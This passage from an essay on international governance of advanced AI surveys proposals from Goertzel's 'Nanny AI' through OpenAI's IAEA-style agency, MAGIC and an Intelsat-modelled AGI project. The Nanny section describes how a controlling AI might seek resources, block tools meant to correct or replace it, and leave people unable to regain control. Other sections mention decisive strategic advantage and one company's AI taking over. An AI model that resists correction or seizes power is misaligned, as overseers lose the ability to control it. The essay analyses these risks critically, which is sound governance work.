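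He started from the claim that nobody can stop technology from advancing. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and governments become less able to keep watch. He thought Joy's relinquishment would fail because if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. He also considered a permanent halt undesirable. He therefore looked for a temporary guardian that people could build sooner than a superintelligence they could trust.

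The Nanny would be mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge number of robots as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its builders would give it explicit goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The goals would include:

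- leaving its own goals alone, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do the rest
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
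- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel called the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. He also said he disliked the whole idea, comparing it to government, which he considered odious but necessary.

When critics said that the plan required a world government, Goertzel answered, "OK, yes it would … sort of." He said that one party could install the Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they ever had. He thought cooperation would become much easier once leaders understood the risks. He also wanted an open, international and democratic project to build the machine, so that its developers would be less likely to add a secret command that made it obey them alone. Like Good in 1962, he described the machine in far more detail than the institution that would create it. He did not say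 how the project would make decisions or which governments would have a vote.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the main technical objection. According to the *Nanny AI* entry on the forum LessWrong, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that reliably acts for people's benefit, however much it redesigns itself. If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right, the Nanny would give people no extra time, because they could not safely switch it on until they knew how to build the superintelligence it was supposed to delay.

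Goertzel answered part of this by proposing that the Nanny hardly rewrite itself at all. This would avoid what he called the thorny philosophical problem of keeping a machine's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. That would help, but the goals on his list would still leave much to solve. To know what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, the machine would have to predict the judgement of billions of people on plans they had never heard of. The goal of preventing threatening technologies is worse, because it would also cover any tool for correcting or replacing the Nanny. The instruction to listen to critics might help, but Goertzel granted that the machine could misunderstand that instruction too. He gave only the reply "Oops" to an imagined reader who asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took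 charge.

Goertzel was also too quick to dismiss the worry that the Nanny would seek power for itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replied that this applied to machines competing with equals, and the Nanny would have none. But *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, describes a more general argument: resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so even a machine without rivals has a reason to acquire them. The Nanny would start with control of much of the world's machinery, and people would have no way to take that control back.

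### Arms control and the singleton

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, asked in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) whether rival states could agree on limits if they expected an intelligence explosion, and he found some reasons for hope. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought AI might destabilise the world so badly that leaders would cooperate more than they usually do. AI could also help states check on each other, since programs of limited ability could search the results of mass surveillance and wiretaps for signs of a secret project. In later work he suggested using machines as inspectors, which a state could allow to see all its secrets if they could report only treaty violations.

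The AI inspector would be valuable because states refuse inspections largely to protect their secrets. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Both would also need it early in the race, and if only very advanced AI can do the job, it will not be available until the race is nearly over.

Others doubted that governments would get as far as negotiating. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post whose readers discussed Shulman's paper, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a visit to the military academy at West Point. Cadets and staff there agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The economist James Miller added scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president considers offering China mutual monitoring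 but decides against it, because each side would show the other a fake programme while its real one, with only twenty software engineers, continued elsewhere.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for cooperation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had earlier introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or even a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement. Whatever its form, a singleton can solve coordination problems that separate states cannot, including arms races. The Baruch Plan would have created something like a singleton for atomic energy.

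Bostrom thought that superintelligence might produce a singleton whether or not anyone planned it. If an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any rival caught up. It might then have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world. If it took many years, several projects would probably advance together and none would dominate. The case for deciding in advance who controls the leading project is therefore strongest if the explosion is fast, when states would also have the least time to decide.

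He used a model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Shulman to explain the danger of a race. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort, between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI does no harm. Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are and thinks a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. A team with a lead of 0.3 can then make a safety effort of 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Two teams that are exactly level put no effort into safety. If they merge, they have no rival and can raise their safety effort to 1.

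The model leaves out most of what makes a merger difficult. Bostrom noted that countries in a joint project would worry that partners might use its ideas in secret national programmes. He still valued collaboration highly because it would reduce haste and the risk of war and make it easier to share the benefits widely. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Researchers and companies could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could write it into law and treaties later. A company might, for example, promise to share any profits above a trillion dollars a year with everyone.

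Bostrom wanted people to make such promises early, while nobody knew who would win. A company gives up very little by promising to share a fortune it will probably never make. For the same reason, the promise is weak evidence of what the company would do if it made the fortune, and by then it might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. A singleton has a similar weakness, because an agency strong enough to end every arms race could also be strong enough to stay in power after going wrong.

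### Objections to global regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey appeared a few months after Bostrom's book. In their view, someone had to make sure that nearly all AGIs were safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing serious harm. They thought regulation had to be global because one uncooperative country could be enough for a catastrophe. They then collected the reasons why global regulation might fail.

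Most academics at the time did not take the danger seriously, so governments had little reason to act. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that governments might still regulate AI for other reasons, because ordinary AI was becoming more autonomous and people were already calling for rules on automated share trading. But they admitted that rules for products would probably not cover basic research.

Goertzel and a co-author had objected that nobody can draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary software, and that governments would not restrict something so profitable because of a speculative risk. They imagined that opinion might change after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, as the first Soviet satellite had done for space flight. But they feared that human-level AI might follow soon after, while new arms control treaties take much longer to negotiate.

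One objection was that AGI might be developed in secret, as Miller's scenario had illustrated. Nuclear weapons need a large industrial base, but several writers thought AGI would need far less. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that frontier research usually takes major investment, which even a modest surveillance effort might detect. The high cost of training frontier models has so far supported their view and contradicted Fredkin's.

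Sotala and Yampolskiy were less optimistic about the willingness of states to cooperate. They noted that governments had struggled to agree on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and that if some countries held back on AI, others would have more reason to hurry. They cited Shulman's hope that fear would bring leaders together, but also Mark Gubrud's argument that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation between them much harder. They left the question open, pointing out that states had successfully regulated many technologies, although few of those offered the first country to develop them such a large military advantage.

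They also warned that researchers who think a rule is silly will obey only the letter of it, so its advocates have to persuade the field as well as governments. They had no answer to lobbying by industries with money at stake, but still favoured regulation because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They said the best form of regulation remained unclear.

### From a treaty to non-binding rules

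Lawyers had begun to suggest what form an international body might take. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty on dangerous emerging technologies was possibly the most detailed. In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies* (2013), Wilson observed that AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering do not fit neatly into existing international law, so countries could develop them largely as they liked. Under his treaty, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers and a check on scientific publications.

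Under this plan, the experts' finding would create a legal duty, unlike that of a scientific panel. States would be giving a committee the power to halt research that might be very lucrative, and they would probably fight over the committee's membership. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), an article for the technology think tank IEET, Wilson and Seth Baum considered giving the work to the UN Environment Programme. They noted that AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, and thought a new body was perhaps the best option. The new body would begin by exploring the benefits, risks and ethics of the technologies.

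In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (2018), the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. Their plan centred on an informal start, with non-binding recommendations and guidelines, though the organisation could become more formal later. States would create it as an intergovernmental organisation, and it would include experts from industry and universities alongside officials. A neutral country would host it to limit political conflict. It would serve as a forum for discussion and set international standards that governments could use in their own laws.

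Erdélyi and Goldsmith drew their reasons partly from research on international law. A binding treaty makes a state's promise more credible, but it takes years to negotiate and limits the state's freedom to act. Governments are especially wary of such limits when they do not know how a technology will develop. They will accept a guideline more readily because they can abandon or revise it if it turns out badly, and companies and scientists can help to write it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wanted to act before countries adopted conflicting laws, which would be harder to reconcile afterwards.

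This makes sense for the problems they had in mind, which included self-driving cars, cryptocurrencies and targeted political advertising as well as autonomous weapons. Carmakers benefit from common standards, and a country has little reason to break a rule that helps its exporters. But in a race for superintelligence, a guideline without inspection or penalties would not remove the temptation to cheat. The organisation would have had to become much stronger to help with that, with its members agreeing to each step.

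States followed the advice to start with non-binding rules, but they used an existing organisation instead of creating the proposed one. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding principles on AI. Several other governments joined them, but China did not.

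## An atomic energy agency for superintelligence, 2023

The principles that the OECD's members adopted in 2019 did not provide for inspectors. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, its co-founder Sam Altman asked the US Congress for a national agency to license the largest models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*. The following week, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two other leaders and co-founders of the company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency with inspectors, modelled on the IAEA.

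### What OpenAI proposed

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority to oversee every project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer released a system and set the level of security around it.

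Inspectors could apply a compute threshold before training starts, because a developer has to arrange for its chips in advance. A capability threshold would be closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a system's capabilities until it exists. Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which need less computation, so the authority would have to keep lowering a compute threshold to catch systems with the same abilities.

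OpenAI's leaders proposed that the authority concentrate on existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. National governments would keep other decisions, such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build anything below the threshold without licences or audits. The three men thought the systems of 2023 were about as risky as other internet technologies, so the exemption covered everything OpenAI was then selling. The exemption was convenient for the company, but it was also sensible, because an agency that had to inspect every chatbot would have little time for the dangerous projects.

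They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up one project and bring many of the existing ones into it, or developers could agree, with the new authority's backing, to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. The proposal gives no figure for this limit and no way to measure it. Suppose the leading system scores 100 on an agreed scale, the nearest rival scores 60, and the limit is 20 per cent a year. Both could reach 120 after a year, because the limit applies only to the frontier, and the leader would lose its advantage. A leader that feared its rival would be unlikely to accept this without very good inspection. But if everyone kept to the limit, developers would have less reason to skimp on safety, since hurrying would gain them little.

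Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that the authority might later impose, and individual countries could then enforce them. OpenAI's leaders thought people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to arrange this.

They rejected the idea of stopping altogether. The cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of developers was rising quickly, so they thought a halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Their own agency would at first need to watch only the few largest projects, but it would need much the same surveillance once small groups could afford to build superintelligence.

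### Guterres and the member states

Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Altman had recently attended a meeting of Guterres's senior managers. Guterres liked the model because the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some limited regulatory functions, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea, TRT World reported.

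Guterres added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. He could appoint advisers on his own authority, and he announced that he would, but he could not oblige any state to admit an inspector. The governments of the countries where the leading developers were based would have to agree to inspections.

Guterres also doubted that fixed rules would work, because the field moves so quickly that they would probably soon be out of date. He preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising together. That approach is hard to combine with an agency like the IAEA, whose inspectors check what they find against definite obligations. Guterres was also less focused on superintelligence than OpenAI was. He had called the briefing to discuss lies and hatred online, and he warned that talk of future catastrophe should not distract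 from the damage digital technology was already doing.

### Four institutions instead of one

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the work of an international body among four institutions.

| Institution | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to assess; political pressure on experts |
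| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force, IAEA | Slow standards; states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Sharing useful systems may spread dangerous ones |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; ITER, a joint experiment in nuclear fusion | Companies may refuse access to models; researchers may leave the laboratories that need them |

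The Governance Organization comes closest to OpenAI's agency, but its inspections would be optional. Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation might instead check each country's laws and how well it enforces them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Most intrusively, it might detect large data centres and send inspectors into them. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, and thought adequate monitoring between rival powers would be highly difficult.

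The Collaborative could give states a reason to accept the inspectors. It would obtain or build advanced AI and offer safe access to countries that joined the agreement. Its experts could also use the technology defensively, for instance to fix weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. But a system capable enough to defend against dangerous AI might itself be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, which might mean leaving out some of the states that most need an incentive to hold back.

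Dividing the work would let governments begin with the commission and the safety project, which require little of them, while they argued about inspection. Neither of these would do much to stop a race, however. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their four institutions were the best arrangement.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The political scientist Robert Trager, who had worked on that paper, also led the group behind the certification plan that Maas and Villalobos summarise. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) called the certifying body the International AI Organization. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them, while national regulators would deal with the companies.

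The group suggested that a certified country might have to license the development and release of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The country would also license firms that train with a large amount of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operators of these centres would account for every specialised chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model.

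The trade barriers against uncertified countries follow a precedent in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

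A hypothetical country called Arland illustrates how this would work for AI. It has one AI company, a data centre with 5,000 chips, a factory that exports car brakes, and no law on AI. Several large economies set up the organisation, and Arland does not join.

1. At first nothing happens. The organisation has no authority over Arland and sends no inspectors.
2. The members' import laws take effect. Arland's company can no longer sell its AI to them. The brake factory used that AI in its designs, so the members refuse the brakes as well.
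3. The factory tries to buy AI from a member country instead. This may fail, because members may also restrict exports of models to uncertified countries. To keep its foreign customers, the factory may have to design its brakes without AI.
4. Members stop selling Arland advanced chips. The data centre carries on with its old ones and falls behind.
5. The government works out the cost. Suppose that Arland exports $10 billion of goods made with AI each year, and that certification would cost it $1 billion a year in regulators and abandoned projects. If members buy 5 per cent of those goods, exclusion costs Arland $0.5 billion and it stays out. If they buy 30 per cent, exclusion costs $3 billion and Arland applies to join.
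6. Arland passes the licensing laws but has too few experts to enforce them. It asks the organisation to monitor its company as a service, and Arland's own courts impose any fines.
7. The organisation certifies Arland, which regains its markets. If members have made enforcement a condition of certification, Arland must now refuse goods from countries that are still outside, and each of those countries loses another customer.

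The last step is the cleverest part of the plan because members must punish outsiders to keep their own certificates. International punishment usually fails because each state hopes another will bear the burden, but here states would need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few important markets left, other members might follow, and the agreement might not survive.

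Enforcement at the border would also be difficult. A customs officer could not tell from testing a brake which AI helped design it, so members would depend on records from the factory's suppliers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further to handle it.

The plan is most convincing for countries like Arland, which want AI mainly for commerce. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will not give it up to sell brakes. It could also put the project under its defence ministry, because the plan excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues chose this exclusion because they thought military agreements would come slowly, expected serious risks to arise first in private companies, and hoped that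 civilian rules would serve as a trial for military ones. That was reasonable in 2023, but it means the plan would have least effect on the kind of race that OpenAI's proposal was meant to control.

### Testing the nuclear comparison

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, and frontier AI similarly needs specialised chips that only a few countries can produce. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of some chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, without any international agency. Trager and colleagues suggest registering each chip under its own identity number, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material.

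The similarity to nuclear material ends once a developer has trained a model. Unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and running it takes far less compute than training it did. An AI agency would therefore have to prevent thefts as carefully as it counted chips, and it might be unable to undo even one.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and OpenAI's leaders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make their plan feasible. But a data centre, unlike an enrichment plant, has many uses. The same one can train a dangerous model, predict the weather or stream films, and an inspector walking through it would see similar racks of machines in each case. To enforce a threshold, the agency would need to know what the chips were calculating. A developer might also spread training over several centres, each too small to need a licence. Partly for this reason, Trager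 and colleagues would have operators report their customers' training.

Military and civil uses are even harder to separate. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a typical weapon needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure the difference. AI has no equivalent measure, and Ho and colleagues point out that systems able to speed up the search for new drugs can also devise dangerous chemicals. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids the problem by using a capability threshold, because an agency does not need to know what a system is for if it is too dangerous for any purpose. The agency would still have to persuade armed forces to let it inspect their systems.

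Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return gained a claim to help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency could make a similar offer, and one that is easier to withdraw. A country that breaks its promises still has its reactor, but a supplier that runs an AI on its own computers can cut off a customer at once. The comparison is weaker for the leading AI powers, because an AI agency would have to restrain them above all, and they are rivals. The nuclear powers kept their own weapons and shared an interest in keeping them from everyone else. Trager and colleagues note that the leading AI powers also share some interests, including avoiding a global catastrophe and keeping dangerous systems away from small groups. A bargain like the nuclear one could therefore help to stop AI from spreading, but it would not by itself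 end a race between the leaders.

Private ownership complicates inspection. States developed the first nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI and have trade secrets to protect. Some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn about other countries' technology, and a visitor to an AI laboratory might only need to remember an idea to take it away. For this reason, Trager and colleagues would leave companies to their national regulators. They also note that after secret Iraqi nuclear sites were discovered in the 1990s, the IAEA began to use intelligence from member states. Those states could brief the director general and a few staff in private, and the agency punished employees who broke confidentiality.

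On the other hand, a government can fine or close a private company under ordinary law and may welcome outside help in supervising it, whereas a government secretly building a bomb would not want outside supervision. This advantage would shrink if governments came to treat their AI companies as part of national defence.

### The IAEA's own record

Even an exact copy of the IAEA might work poorly. Quartz pointed out that North Korea expelled inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that the agency's director general complained in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. Trager and colleagues add that referring violations to the UN Security Council is slow and highly political.

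Defenders can reply that an agency is useful even when it cannot stop a violation. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, which alerted other governments fourteen years before North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006. Those governments failed to stop it, but they would have known much less without inspectors. A warning is less useful when there is less time to act on it, and with superintelligence there may be far less than fourteen years. An AI agency would probably need the authority to suspend a project while governments decided what to do, and the IAEA has no such authority.

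The comparison therefore supports a body that counts chips, visits large data centres and warns governments of trouble. It gives much less support to the idea that such a body could restrain a great power that wanted to go ahead, so it does not settle whether an agency is worth having.

### The proposal in 2026

Altman was still promoting the idea three years later. On 19 February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, and that it should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. The Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reported that he said in the same speech that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reported that he also said the world needed regulation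 "urgently", and that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

Altman's timetable is hard to reconcile with his choice of the IAEA as a model. If states had created an AI agency on the day of his speech and it had taken as long as the IAEA to get its first inspection rules, the rules would have arrived in February 2030, about two years after he expected early superintelligence. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit, but they left more time for its standards.

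Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observed that the United States opposed formal structures for governing AI globally, although its endorsement of the summit's declaration suggested that it might support voluntary cooperation. A certification scheme could begin without the United States, but it would lack a very large market and the home government of several leading developers.

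Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist and senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He found calls for a comprehensive ban politically understandable but thought that verifying one was "practically impossible", because advanced work may be secret, AI has a huge number of users, and it can be built into many kinds of civil and military systems. He also thought the Pentagon's attitude would matter a great deal, because American officers understood how hard AI was to control.

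The number of users is a weak objection to OpenAI's plan, which would exempt nearly all of them and inspect a few enormous projects, though it is a strong objection to a ban on all AI. Secrecy is a better objection to the plan, because if a government hides its most advanced work inside a military programme, inspectors may not know where to look, and no agency can visit a site that a great power will not open. Kozyulin spoke as a scholar, not for the Russian government, but a state that believes verification is impossible has little reason to negotiate about it.

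In September Altman spoke to the UN Security Council and urged rival states to cooperate, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. The following month he discussed the future of superintelligence with OpenAI's staff. The news site The Information reported the conversation on 19 October, citing people familiar with it, and Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* relayed its account. Altman reportedly described three possibilities and seemed to favour one of them, an international inspectorate like the IAEA. In another, which he called terrible, a single company's AI improves itself until the company can stop everyone else from competing. In the third, the leading laboratories join in an organisation like CERN. He called this the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

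## A single international laboratory

Demis Hassabis had spoken in favour of a joint effort months before Altman named the plan after him. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came near.

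People use the name "CERN for AI" for two very different institutions. One is an open research centre that would give scientists from many countries the computers their universities cannot afford, while everyone else could carry on building AI as before. Chatham House described such a centre for research on the risks of AI, and pointed out that it would need privileged access to AI companies' models and training data. The other is an exclusive site, the only place where the dangerous work would be allowed. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility for training all frontier models, with an inspectorate to supervise their release.

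Only the exclusive site, with a monopoly like the one in the Baruch Plan, would end a race. Scientists at an open centre might discover how to make AI safer, but companies rushing to develop it could ignore their findings, and a centre that trained its own frontier models would itself be competing in the race.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage suggests that a few companies and countries first design secure chips and data centres together. They would then agree on a safety plan, and only after that build AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute versions of it around the world. He puts security first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners had pooled. The project would become the leading developer by outgrowing its rivals, and would not start with a ban.

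### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* for a single facility and a ban on comparable work elsewhere. They thought that inspecting a finished system was too late, because dangerous abilities might appear during training. Someone would have to watch the training and be able to abort it, which they thought required both measures.

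They suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations outside the laboratory. Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence at that level. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would verify one another's enforcement. Later, the governments would track advanced chips and stop selling them to countries outside the agreement. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal.

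The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would gradually make it more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The site would be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups. They would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and would be barred from similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as a location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets.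 The example is weak because the project kept its secret from the American public but not from Soviet intelligence, which had informants at Los Alamos.

Any country could join, but few would see the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that openness and security conflict, and proposed that many countries join the ban but few take part in the laboratory. Members would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. If the researchers later built general systems they could control, members would also share the profits.

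The weakness of this bargain is that members would accept the ban at once, while most of the rewards would come later and depend on research that may not succeed. Nobody knows how to prove a system like GPT-4 safe, so the consortium might spend many years on its first task. The medical discoveries would help in the meantime, but members could build many specialised systems without the consortium. A government that could not see the research would also have to trust other governments' claims that the delay was necessary.

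Successful safety research could be hard to share. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller and more predictable model. The same method might make the largest models much more powerful. The consortium would therefore vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, and might have to withhold some of its best work from the governments that fund it.

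The paper does not discuss whether states would agree to any of this. In its scenario, the United States and a few others would ban large training runs at home and then turn their bans into a treaty. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), says that development would go ahead once world leaders and experts had decided it was safe, so it matters who gets to vote on that decision.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

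The United States faced a similar question about communications satellites in the early 1960s. It had the best technology and could have built a system alone, but it wanted other countries to take part, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In August 1964 it and its partners founded Intelsat, an international consortium that would own the satellites.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which the UK Foreign Office reprinted in 1966, gave each member votes in proportion to its contribution. The founders estimated the cost at $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million and the British share to $16.8 million.

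| Founding member | Share of cost and votes, per cent |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten others together | 5.7 |

Members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a majority of votes was enough for ordinary business, so the United States, with 61 votes, could decide alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. Britain and West Germany together could add 14.5 votes to the American total, which was enough, but France and West Germany could add only 12.2. The other eighteen members had 39 votes in total, so they could never overrule the United States.

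If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5, the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision but could not block it permanently if those three countries sided with the United States.

The treaty also capped the combined share of countries that joined later at 17 per cent, so the United States would keep at least 83 per cent of its original 61 per cent, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the original share as 60.1 per cent. That is probably a slip, since the same calculation would then leave the United States with 49.9 per cent, less than a majority. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a legal note on the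 treaty, also gives 61.0 per cent.

Besides votes, the smaller members received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions that came out of the work, and a chance to win contracts. European governments, which had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, also obtained a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent, and Intelsat gradually took over management from Comsat, the American company that had run the system.

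By then Intelsat had succeeded. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. A Soviet rival founded in 1971 remained small. The Americans had agreed to give up some control later in return for a quick deal on favourable terms.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill applied the same idea to AI. He described the note as work in progress. He tentatively favoured an international project but was sure many of his details were wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips.

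The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, including non-members that had agreed not to train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. The founders would ban frontier training outside the project, and the draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, a thousand times MAGIC's.

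Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could again make them alone. It could also block any decision. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the goals its developers train it to follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds, so if even one of them refused, the United States would need support from other shareholders.

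Companies could buy the 23 per cent of shares that is for sale, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought them all and members counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two thirds alone. Only the requirement for six founders' support would then stop it from deciding by itself. MacAskill includes that requirement in his summary, but the draft treaty at the end of his note mentions only the two-thirds vote. To prevent the United States from deciding alone, negotiators would have to restore the requirement or count the companies' shares in the total.

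The money for countries outside the project would be modest at first. Half of the reserved 10 per cent of profit is divided equally between countries in good standing, and half is divided by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 200 countries with a total of 8 billion people were in good standing, each country would receive $250 million a year plus $6.25 per person. A country of 40 million people would receive $500 million, or $12.50 per person. A government would hardly abandon a promising AI programme for that amount. Access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate the country's sovereignty might matter more.

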